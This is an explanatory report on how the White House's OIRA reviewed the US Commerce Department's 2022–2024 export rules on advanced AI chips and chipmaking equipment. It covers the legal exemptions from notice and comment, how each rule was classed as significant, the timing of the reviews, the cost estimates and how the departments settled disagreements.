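# White House review of the US chip export rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

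## What does OIRA do, and what were the chip rules?

Between October 2022 and December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued four rules in three rounds. They restricted exports, mainly to China, of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Federal agencies normally have to send an important rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before they publish it. OIRA compares the draft with the President's policies and gathers the views of other departments. Export controls fit awkwardly into this system because they are both economic regulation and foreign policy.

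### OIRA and its review

Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, according to the White House's *Information and Regulatory Affairs*. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the Executive Office of the President. The head of OIRA is called the Administrator.

OIRA's power to review rules comes mostly from *Executive Order #12866*, which President Bill Clinton signed on 30 September 1993 and which still governs the process. Under the order, an agency should identify the problem it wants to solve, consider alternatives, and adopt a rule only after a reasoned finding that the benefits justify the costs. It should also avoid rules that conflict with those of other agencies. These are a President's instructions to subordinates and create no rights that outsiders can enforce in court, so a chip exporter could not sue BIS merely for departing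 from them.

OIRA may review only a "significant regulatory action". In the 1993 text, that means an action likely to result in a rule that may do any of the following:

1. affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to the economy as a whole, to one sector of it, to jobs, productivity or competition, to health, safety or the environment, or to state, local or tribal governments and communities;
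2. clash seriously with something that another agency has done or plans to do, or get in its way;
3. make a material difference to what entitlements, grants, loan programs or user fees mean for the budget, or to what their recipients may claim and what they owe;
4. pose novel questions of law or policy, whether these come from legal mandates, from the President's priorities or from the principles that the order lays down.

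A rule has to meet only one of these tests. The wording is loose ("likely to result in a rule that may"), and a rule can meet the economic test by materially harming a single industry, even if nobody can show a $100 million effect. Officials call a rule that meets the economic test "economically significant" or "section 3(f)(1)" significant, after the test's clause in the order. The order does not cover some military and foreign affairs rules.

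President Joe Biden changed two of the tests on 6 April 2023 in Executive Order 14094, the White House's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* (2023). The order raised the dollar threshold to $200 million and required the Administrator to adjust it every three years for growth in gross domestic product. Under the test for novel issues, an issue no longer had to be novel, but central review had to "meaningfully further" the President's priorities or the order's principles, and the Administrator had to authorize the use of this test case by case. The October 2022 chip rule therefore came out under the 1993 tests, and the 2023 and 2024 rules came out under Biden's.

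President Donald Trump revoked Biden's version on 20 January 2025, less than two years after Biden issued it, along with many other orders (Federal Register, 2025). This "effectively restored" the $100 million threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*. That figure also appears in the definition accompanying OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a public list of pending rules dated 19 July 2026. Trump kept the 1993 order itself. In February 2025 he extended it to independent regulatory agencies, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

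A review begins when an agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules, marking those it considers significant. OIRA has ten working days to designate others as significant, and its Administrator can waive review of a rule the agency has marked. For each significant rule, the agency submits the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is necessary, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits.

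For a rule that meets the economic test, the agency must also supply the underlying analysis of benefits and costs, with figures as far as feasible. The costs include those to the government, to the businesses that must comply, and to productivity, employment and competitiveness. The agency must analyze reasonable alternatives too, including milder ones such as improving the existing regulation, and explain why it prefers its own plan. In an emergency, the agency notifies OIRA as soon as possible and does as much of this as is practicable.

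OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices with an interest in it, and the agency revises or defends the text in response to their comments. Cass Sunstein, OIRA's Administrator from 2009 to 2012, described the office in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013) as above all an "information aggregator" that collects knowledge from officials in many different places. In remarks that The Regulatory Review published, he complained that the usual name, "OIRA review", hides how many specialists across the government take part. Sunstein was defending his old office against its critics, but the order supports him on this point, since one of its stated reasons for central review is to keep one agency's decisions from conflicting with another's. The White House advisers the order names include the President's national security adviser, who has an obvious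 interest in an export rule.

If the Administrator cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request. Only the OMB Director, the head of the agency issuing the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest in it can start that appeal.

OIRA normally has 90 calendar days to finish a review. The OMB Director can extend the period once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can also ask for more time. If OIRA has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed, the limit is 45 days. Reviews typically take about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Crews counted 449 rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025, 98 of them economically significant.

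Reviews can run past this limit. OIRA's list of July 2026 included four BIS rules, one of which, on sanctions against Sudan, had been under review for 122 days. In a memorandum of October 2025, OIRA promised faster reviews, of 28 or 14 days, but only for rules that cut regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains that OIRA sees some drafts informally before agencies submit them, so the formal dates can understate its involvement.

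A review can end in four main ways:

- OIRA approves the draft as it stands.
- OIRA approves it with changes. The official phrase is "consistent with change", and this is the commonest result, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The phrase gives no clue to who wanted the change or how much it mattered.
- OIRA returns the draft to the agency for reconsideration, with a written explanation. Weak analysis is one possible reason and conflict with the President's policies is another. A return does not necessarily mean that OIRA opposes the rule.
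- The agency withdraws the draft.

The agency may not publish the rule or otherwise release it to the public until OIRA finishes or waives its review, or lets the time limit run out without returning the draft. Afterwards, the agency has to identify the substantive changes between the draft it submitted and the final text, and point out those that OIRA suggested. OIRA has to release the documents it exchanged with the agency. It also keeps a public log of its contacts with outsiders. OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* explains that any outsider may ask for a meeting about a rule under review.

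### BIS and its powers

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority for the chip rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). That act directs BIS to control items that could serve threatening military programs, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. It also declares that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing, so BIS has a statutory reason to worry about what its controls cost American firms. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which items need a license, for which destinations and uses. The EAR also contain the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not ship specified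 items without a license. Each chip rule amends the EAR.

### The three rounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) required a license to send China advanced computing chips or computers that contain them. It also required a license for certain chipmaking equipment, and for other items bound for Chinese supercomputers or for the production of advanced chips. BIS would review most applications under the new chip controls with a presumption of denial. US citizens and companies also needed a license to help make certain advanced chips in China, even if the goods they supplied were not otherwise subject to US controls. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing power to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance.

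Many of the chips come from factories outside the United States, and BIS regulated them through its foreign direct product rules. Under such a rule, the United States claims control over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools. BIS limits each rule to particular combinations of product, destination, customer or use. In October 2022 it created two such rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened a third to cover more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List.

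All four rules were interim final rules, which bind exporters without a prior proposal while the agency takes comments. The October 2022 rule drew 43 responses. Some companies complained that only a handful of experts could understand it, and others that foreign competitors would make the sales that US firms lost. BIS disagreed that the rule was too complex but simplified the text. BIS also had gaps in the controls to close. It had already extended them to Macau in January 2023 because it feared that goods would pass from there to the mainland.

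The second round, in October 2023, consisted of two rules. The chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed which chips were controlled and extended the license requirement to many more countries, to stop buyers from getting around the controls. For most of the added countries, the bureau presumed that it would approve a license unless the recipient or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

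The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) used the equipment rule to control more types of chipmaking machine and to apply the controls to Macau and all the arms-embargoed countries. Many companies had objected that the United States was acting alone. BIS replied that the matter was too urgent to wait and that it expected the multilateral export control regime to adopt the controls later.

China's response to these restrictions led to the third round. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited Chinese spending on semiconductor research, additional factories and domestic makers of chip equipment. The bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI processors depend on, and to more chipmaking equipment and software. It also created two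 more foreign direct product rules, which went further than the earlier ones. A foreign-made machine could now come under US control because it contained a chip that another factory had made with US tools. The law firm Covington called this a new approach and judged that foreign equipment containing any chip made with US-designed machinery was likely to qualify.

In a companion rule issued the same day, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List. This was partly a response to companies that had commented on the earlier rules and asked the government to name the Chinese factories it was worried about. BIS had not yet finished responding to the comments on the 2023 rules.

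| Rule | Released | Published in the *Federal Register* | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 7 October 2022 | 13 October 2022 | In stages: 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 |
| 2023 chip rule | 17 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
| 2023 equipment rule | 17 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 for nearly all provisions |
| December 2024 rule | 2 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with compliance on most provisions due by 31 December |

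The release date matters more for OIRA review than the date of publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, because the 1993 order forbids an agency to release a rule in any form while a review is pending. OIRA therefore had to finish any review of the October 2022 rule by 7 October, and any review of the December 2024 rule by 2 December. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect six days before publication, and the December 2024 rule took effect three days before.

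## Why could Commerce issue the rules without proposing them first?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule in the *Federal Register* and invite written comments. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with an explanation, and the rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later. A court can strike the rule down if the agency skips a step without a legal excuse or ignores important objections.

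BIS had two legal grounds for issuing the chip rules without proposing them first. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the notice-and-comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and the APA itself exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function.

### Section 1762 and the courts

Section 1762 is codified as section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. With narrow exceptions, it exempts everything the government does under ECRA's export control provisions from most of the APA. The exemption covers section 553, which contains the requirements for proposal, comment and delayed effect, and sections 701 to 706, which let people sue an agency over its decisions. So an exporter who thought BIS should have asked for comments first could not sue under the APA on that ground.

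Congress did require the President to notify the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain the reasons for it.

An earlier law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, also exempted Commerce's export control decisions from judicial review under the APA. Until Congress allowed some limited review in 1988, those decisions were "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court", according to the National Academies. The 1979 act later lapsed, and the government continued the controls under an emergency powers statute. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, observed that this statute did not mention judicial review. The APA, however, authorizes review of final agency action in general. In 2018, ECRA again exempted export controls from review under the APA.

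A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted far outside its powers, but these claims are hard to win. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued after Commerce put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. It had to show, among other things, that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The D.C. Circuit found no such prohibition, according to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). In an opinion available from Justia, a trial court also dismissed FedEx's complaint that the export rules denied it due process and went beyond ECRA. If Commerce relied on classified information, it may show that information to the judge alone, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*.

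ECRA does provide for a notice and comment period in one place, section 1758, which deals with emerging and foundational technologies. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was not using section 1758 for the new equipment controls because it urgently needed to counter China's actions.

### The foreign-affairs exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited both grounds in three of the four rules. In October 2022 it wrote that section 1762 was sufficient authority, and that the rule was "also independently exempt" as a military or foreign affairs function. It used the same wording in the 2023 chip rule and the December 2024 rule. In the 2023 equipment rule it cited only section 1762 and gave no reason, though the omission probably made no legal difference.

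That is because the foreign-affairs exemption is an exception to section 553 of the APA. If section 1762 applies, section 553 does not, and there is nothing left to be exempt from. The exemption is a fallback. It might matter if part of a rule rested on another statute, and BIS did name one in October 2022, a law of 2000 on trade sanctions, as authority for the rule "to the extent it applies". It is also a weaker shield than section 1762, since it lifts the requirements for making a rule but leaves the APA's right to sue in place. (Executive Order 12866 has a similarly worded exclusion, but that one concerns OIRA review.)

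Courts have tended to read the exemption narrowly. In *Mast Industries v. Regan*, a case about textile imports, the court held that the exemption applies only to the extent that a rule's subject is "clearly and directly involved" in a foreign affairs function. Rules that carry out agreements with foreign governments qualify automatically. The Court of International Trade later distinguished *Mast* in a case about President Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods, because the United States and China completed their trade agreement only after the tariffs were in place.

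The chip rules did not carry out an international agreement either. The argument for exempting them would still probably be stronger than it was for the tariffs, because BIS justified the rules by citing China's weapons programs and military planning. Section 1762 makes it unlikely that a court will ever have to decide.

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rubio issues broad declaration on foreign affairs exception*. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) reported that agencies had already been claiming the foreign affairs exemption more often.

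The trade lawyer Lawrence Friedman doubted that Rubio's declaration would bind anyone. He said in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) that courts will decide what counts as a foreign affairs function. A former official told the same publication that the declaration was unlikely to change how agencies issue export controls in the near term, because ECRA already has its own exemption. The declaration could matter more for another office in BIS, which restricts imports such as Chinese connected vehicles under the emergency powers statute.

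The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyze how a rule will affect small businesses and look for ways to reduce the burden on them, but only if the law requires the agency to publish a proposal first. BIS therefore prepared no such analysis for any of the four rules. One commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that smaller companies would either not know whether they were complying or would "over-comply" by giving up legitimate sales.

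### What happened to the comments

Because section 553 did not apply, the APA did not require BIS to collect or answer comments on its interim final rules. BIS said so in the 2023 equipment rule, adding that it was seeking comments "anyway".

| Rule | Took effect | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | From 7 October 2022 | 12 December 2022, later moved to 31 January 2023 |
| 2023 chip and equipment rules | 17 November 2023 for most provisions | 18 December 2023, later moved to 17 January 2024 |
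| April 2024 corrections | 4 April 2024 | 29 April 2024 |
| December 2024 rule | 2 December 2024, with compliance on most provisions due by 31 December | 31 January 2025 |

In every case, companies had to start complying before the deadline for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the first deadline to give people more time to study the rule and benefit from its public briefings. It gave the same reasons a year later in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

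BIS answered the 43 responses to the October 2022 rule in October 2023, more than eight months after the extended deadline. Some of them clearly changed the text:

- The 2022 rule measured chips partly in trillions of operations per second. Commenters objected that it did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the measure was ambiguous. After working with an advisory committee of outside experts, it substituted a new one, "total processing performance", with criteria for calculating it.
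- The rule covered machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating. A commenter pointed out that "electroless" plating could do the same job, and BIS added it. In this case a comment made the controls stricter.
- Another control mentioned equipment for depositing tungsten. A commenter called this an apparent mistake, because chipmakers had used such equipment on much older kinds of chip for more than two decades. BIS rewrote the control to specify which tungsten equipment it meant.
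- BIS had left out a license exception that lets companies send certain items abroad temporarily for testing and repair. It admitted that this was an "inadvertent oversight".

On 4 April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another interim final rule to correct "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rules and clarify other points. The 166-page rule also added a new license exception, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor* that some of the changes were substantive. The corrections took effect the day they were issued, and BIS allowed 25 days for comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the industry's trade body, filed its comments on the last day.

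By December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had not issued a final version of any of these rules. It had answered the comments on the October 2022 rule by issuing two more interim final rules. In the December 2024 rule, it promised to address the outstanding comments on the 2023 rules and the April corrections, and any new comments, "as needed in a subsequent rule", but set no date.

### Speed against consultation

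BIS's main argument for issuing rules without proposing them first is that buyers would use any warning to stock up. In 2023, replying to a commenter who had asked for longer delays before rules take effect, BIS said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. BIS offered no figures, but the incentive to stock up is obvious, and a public proposal would create the same incentive as a delayed start.

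The delay could also have been much longer than six months. BIS answered the comments on the October 2022 rule a year after releasing it. If it had proposed the rule first and worked at the same pace, the controls would have begun around October 2023.

One commenter said that until recent years BIS normally sought technical advice from the public and its advisory committees before publishing a rule. BIS replied that the commenter might be thinking of an earlier reform, in which it took over items that the State Department already controlled. Those items stayed under control while people commented, so there was no comparable urgency. BIS said that before that reform, too, the vast majority of its rules took effect without being proposed first. It added that it still publishes proposals under section 1758, and that it had consulted its advisory committees before the October 2022 rule.

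Critics argued that early consultation prevents mistakes. Several commenters on the October 2022 rule accepted that emergencies happen but said that a rule this broad and complex needed meaningful discussion with industry beforehand. One said that BIS had not seemed ready to explain the rule in the days after publication. BIS pointed to its written guidance, its staff training and an hour-long public briefing on the day of publication. But it agreed that comments before a rule takes effect can reduce unintended consequences, and said it had chosen an interim final rule partly because it expected some unintended consequences.

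In *Foreign Affairs Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for US Trade Rules* (Mondaq, 2025), the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent argued for prior comment on trade rules in general. It wrote that comments on proposed rules have often led agencies to correct errors, adjust standards and clear up ambiguities. The firm acknowledged that existing exceptions such as ECRA's tend to cover matters more directly tied to international security.

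The history of the chip rules gives the critics some good evidence. Outsiders spotted the tungsten wording and the missing license exception, and they could have done so before the rule took effect. The April 2024 corrections are more ambiguous. They fixed errors that BIS had made despite having a full round of comments, although outsiders had not been able to comment on the new text itself. BIS also did not always underestimate the burden on companies. It predicted that the October 2022 rule would bring 1,700 extra license applications a year, and later said that fewer had arrived.

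BIS has the stronger argument on new restrictions, because advance warning could let buyers stockpile and defeat the purpose. Even so, it judged in 2023 that it could delay most provisions by a month. The risk of stockpiling is a reason to impose controls before taking comments, but it doesn't explain how long BIS then takes to answer them. BIS had left the comments on the 2023 rules unanswered for more than ten months when it issued the December 2024 rule.

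## Were the rules "significant", and did OIRA review them?

BIS classed its four chip rules in three ways. In October 2022 it called its rule not significant because Executive Order 12866 excludes military and foreign affairs rules. A year later it called both of its new rules significant. In December 2024 it again called its rule not significant, but without the foreign affairs argument. Clear evidence of an OIRA review exists only for the two 2023 rules.

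| Rule | BIS's classification in the text | Reason given there |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Not a "significant regulatory action" | It pertains to a military or foreign affairs function, under section 3(d)(2) of the order |
| 2023 chip rule | Designated a "significant regulatory action" | None |
| 2023 equipment rule | Designated a "significant regulatory action" | None |
| December 2024 rule | "Has not been determined to be" a significant regulatory action | None |

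### The exclusion BIS claimed in 2022

An action can be a significant regulatory action only if it meets the order's definition of a "regulation" or "rule". Section 3(d)(2) excludes rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" from that definition. But the order still covers two kinds of these rules: procurement regulations and "regulations involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services".

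In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted the order's words about military and foreign affairs functions but left out the exceptions. The rule controls exports, so BIS's claim to the exclusion depends on whether advanced chips and chipmaking machines are "non-defense" articles. The order does not define that term, and BIS did not discuss it in the paragraph where it claimed the exclusion.

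The best argument for BIS is that the chips have military uses. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down barriers between civilian and defense industry, makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for military use. If nobody can separate civilian chips from military ones once they reach China, it makes some sense to treat them all as defense articles. BIS also linked the work of US citizens in advanced Chinese chip plants to missile and nuclear programs.

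The argument against BIS starts from the usual meaning of "defense articles" in US export law, which is the weapons and military equipment on a list that the State Department controls. On that reading, nearly everything BIS controls is non-defense, and the exception covers its rules almost by design. BIS itself wrote that chipmaking equipment had great commercial promise in communications, health care and transportation. If a possible military use made something a defense article, the exception would apply to hardly any export controls, since military use is a main reason for having them.

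The reading against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is stronger, and BIS's later practice supports it. In the 2023 chip rule, BIS controlled the same kinds of chip for much the same reasons. It again claimed the APA's foreign-affairs exemption, but it reported that the rule was significant under Executive Order 12866. Those positions are consistent if chips are non-defense articles, because a rule can then involve foreign affairs and still be subject to OIRA review.

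BIS might have had a firmer basis in section 3(d)(4), which lets OIRA's Administrator exempt other categories of rules, but it cited no such exemption. If BIS misread the order, the mistake had no legal consequence, because outsiders cannot enforce the order in court.

### The changes in 2023 and 2024

BIS did not say in either 2023 rule which test for significance the rule had met, or why section 3(d)(2) no longer applied. No official appears to have explained the change publicly. President Biden's April 2023 order does not account for the change, because it made the tests harder to meet.

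There are two possible explanations, but both are guesses. The first is that waiting for a review carried less risk in October 2023, when BIS was revising controls already in force, than in October 2022, when it was imposing controls that it considered urgent. The second is that government lawyers had looked at the exclusion again and decided it did not fit.

The December 2024 classification is puzzling for a different reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the order as a whole and not section 3(d)(2), so it seems to have accepted that the order covered the rule but not that the rule met any of the tests for significance. Yet in this rule the bureau claimed control over foreign-made machines because of a single chip inside them.

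Under Biden's version of the tests, the 2024 rule may not have been significant because OIRA's Administrator did not authorize the use of the test for policy issues. The rule would then have had to meet one of the other tests. This is only a partial explanation, because the same tests applied in October 2023, when both rules were significant. Someone must have judged the 2024 rule differently, but the public does not know who or why. BIS's wording does not make clear whether OIRA considered the question.

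### Conflicting labels in the *Federal Register*

The *Federal Register*'s online entry for the October 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) marks it as significant, although BIS wrote in the rule itself that it was not.

The likely cause is that BIS used the same regulation identifier number, 0694-AI94, for the October 2022 rule and the 2023 chip rule. The entry for the chip rule, under Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), links to the same item in the 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned rules. That item has the title of a later update to the controls and the category "Other Significant", which the agenda uses for rules that are significant but do not meet the economic test. The website has apparently applied the later item's status to the 2022 rule.

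Another entry supports this inference. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which revised the chip controls and added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. The *Federal Register* entry for that rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to an agenda item called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The data attached to a rule can therefore describe a later plan to repeal it, so the text of the October 2022 rule is better evidence of how BIS classed it at the time.

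The December 2024 rule has its own number, 0694-AJ74. Its entry categorizes it as "Substantive, Nonsignificant" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), which agrees with the rule's text.

### Later chip rules

The *Federal Register* also marks the AI diffusion rule as significant, but that label may apply to the planned repeal, so it does not establish how BIS classified the original rule.

BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it decides case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS wrote that the rule was significant under section 3(f) of Executive Order 12866. It also claimed an exemption from Executive Order 14192, President Trump's 2025 order requiring agencies to offset new rules by repealing old ones, because the rule's main direct benefit was to national security.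 BIS therefore treated a chip export rule as both a national security measure and a rule covered by Executive Order 12866, which is hard to reconcile with its position in October 2022.

OIRA was reviewing another BIS rule in the autumn of 2026, but it is unclear whether the rule concerns chips. OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a list of 173 pending reviews from about 21 October, gives its title only as "Change to the EAR". OIRA had received the rule on 14 September.

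Such vague titles are not unusual for BIS. In March 2026 it sent OIRA a final rule titled "Revisions to the EAR". The Unified Agenda's entire summary was one sentence saying that BIS was amending the EAR, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EAR Revision Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Companies can therefore see on OIRA's public list that BIS has a rule under review but have no idea whether it affects them.

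### The October 2023 reviews

Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rules, recorded most of the steps in the 2023 reviews from OIRA's own announcements:

- On Wednesday 4 October, OIRA reportedly posted the equipment rule as under review.
- On Tuesday 10 October, OIRA announced that it had received the chip rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Semiconductor Manufacturing Final Rule to OMB* (2023).
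- On Friday 13 October, OIRA announced that it had approved the equipment rule "consistent with change", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Interim Final Rule on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- Probably on Monday 16 October, OIRA announced that it had approved the chip rule, also "consistent with change".
- On Tuesday 17 October, BIS released both rules.

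The chip rule's approval date is inferred. Chemical Facility Security News reported the approval the day after OIRA announced it and mentioned that BIS had submitted the rule the week before, so the announcement came after the weekend of 14 and 15 October. OIRA also had to finish its review before BIS could release the rule on the 17th.

Based on these dates, OIRA reviewed the equipment rule in about nine days and the chip rule in about six, compared with a typical two and a half months. The chip rule filled 60 pages of the *Federal Register*, and the blog called its approval "an extremely quick turnaround". The six-day review would be easier to understand if OIRA had seen the draft informally before BIS submitted it, or if BIS had already agreed on the text with other departments. If reviewers first saw the chip rule when BIS submitted it, they had very little time to question it.

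Both texts changed during review. For example, the chip rule's title covered both "advanced computing items" and "semiconductor manufacturing items" when OIRA received the draft, but no longer mentioned the manufacturing items when OIRA approved it. OIRA did not necessarily want this change. BIS had moved the manufacturing controls into the separate equipment rule, and OIRA's first notice may have used an older title.

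The short reviews also left outsiders little time to ask OIRA for a meeting. BIS had listed the chip rule in the spring 2023 Unified Agenda, as a planned response to comments on the October 2022 rule, but it had not listed the equipment rule. A company that relied on the agenda would have learned of the equipment rule less than two weeks before its release.

### October 2022 and December 2024

BIS's classifications of the October 2022 and December 2024 rules imply that it did not have to submit them to OIRA for review. No formal review of either rule is known, but that is only weak evidence that OIRA played no part.

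OIRA could have read the drafts informally. It might also have helped decide that the December 2024 rule was not significant, since it can overrule an agency's classification. The October 2022 rule is less likely to have gone through that classification process, because BIS argued that the order did not apply to that rule.

Shared regulation numbers make the history harder to trace. A review filed under 0694-AI94 could belong to any of several rules, and only its dates would show which. OIRA received another draft on 27 November 2023, under the title that the Unified Agenda now attaches to 0694-AI94, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Semiconductor Final Rule to OMB* (2023). That draft may have been an early version of the corrections that BIS issued in April 2024.

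### What BIS told the public about costs

BIS published most of the figures in the rules to comply with another law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to estimate how much time people will spend on government forms.

| Rule | Extra license applications a year | Other filings |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 1,700 | No figure |
| 2023 chip rule | 200 | 3,000 notifications a year, taking 950 hours |
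| 2023 equipment rule | No figure | Minimal record-keeping for 11 companies |
| December 2024 rule | 75 | 10 notifications about high-bandwidth memory; 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 306 annual confirmations about certain Chinese factories; up to 3 urgent notices |

The 3,000 notifications came from a new license exception in the 2023 chip rule. The exception let companies ship some less powerful chips to China without a license if they told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days ahead and BIS did not object. BIS did not expect the 200 applications to raise its overall estimate, because it had received fewer than 1,700 applications in the first year of the controls. For the equipment rule, BIS predicted that the total burden would fall, because the new exclusions would reduce it by more than covering additional countries would increase it.

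These estimates cover a very small part of the cost. BIS assumed that an application takes 29.4 minutes, so 1,700 applications a year would take exporters about 830 hours in total. The filings expected under the December 2024 rule would take only about 120 hours. The figures exclude the work of determining whether a product needs a license. One organization that commented on the October 2022 rule put the number of affected components, software and other items in the tens of millions, and said each would need marking, analysis or some other handling.

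The number of applications is also a poor guide to how much a rule restricts trade. In the January 2026 rule, BIS predicted 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when BIS decides case by case than when it presumes denial. By the same reasoning, a strict rule can produce few applications because companies give up on the sales. This may partly explain why BIS received fewer applications than it expected after October 2022.

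BIS did not estimate lost sales or total cost in the rulemaking statements of any of the four rules. One commenter had told BIS that a proper economic analysis would need information from industry, and BIS agreed that such information was important.

Classing a rule as significant made little difference to the analysis in its text. In both 2023 rules, BIS noted that agencies must assess costs and benefits and choose the approach with the greatest net benefit. It repeated this in the December 2024 rule, which it did not class as significant. None of these statements included a figure for net benefits.

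For the 2023 rules, though, BIS had to give OIRA an assessment of costs and benefits, and a fuller one if the rules met the economic test. If the "Other Significant" label applied to the chip rule as well as to the later update, it suggests that officials thought the chip rule did not meet that test. But the test covers harms like the lost sales that companies had warned of. In February 2024, the *Federal Register*'s data showed no supporting documents in the chip rule's public docket, though BIS may have released its assessment elsewhere.

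## Where did the departments disagree, and what could OIRA's review change?

### How the departments agree on a rule

In an October 2023 Reuters story carried by VOA, former officials said that OMB generally does not post an export rule as under review until the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments agree on its content. Officials can still raise issues during OMB's clearance, which can slow a rule down, according to a later Reuters story in Greek City Times.

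Much of the bargaining over a rule happens before the public record begins, so the changes an agency must disclose after a review do not include what it had already given up to win the other departments' agreement.

Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for foreign and military policy, often broker that agreement, but on the chip rules they were also one of the parties. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history (2026), which draws on interviews with former officials, the NSC's technology directorate had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021, in a strategy paper that the council's cabinet-level committee approved. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), several former officials described Tarun Chhabra, who ran the directorate, as a key architect of the controls who brought Commerce, Defense, Energy and State together.

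Postings come so late that outsiders read them as a sign that a rule is coming soon. Reuters did so in October 2023, first for the equipment rule and a week later for the chip rule. China probably learned less from the postings than companies did, since US officials had already warned it to expect new restrictions that month.

A posting shows a rule's title but not its thresholds. It still gives buyers some warning, which may partly explain why the October 2023 reviews were so short.

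### Rules, licenses and the Entity List

Disputes about chip exports can concern three kinds of decision, each with its own procedure.

| Decision | Who makes it | If departments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a rule | BIS writes it and normally gets the agreement of State, Defense and Energy | They negotiate, often through the NSC staff, and the President can decide |
| A license application | BIS, after State, Defense and Energy have had the chance to review it | They can appeal through three committees and then to the President |
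| Adding a company to the Entity List | A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | The majority wins, but the losing side can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President |

License disputes follow strict deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The other departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary selects, decides within 14 days. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, where the four secretaries vote. Each body has 11 days to decide. The last appeal goes to the President, who has no deadline.

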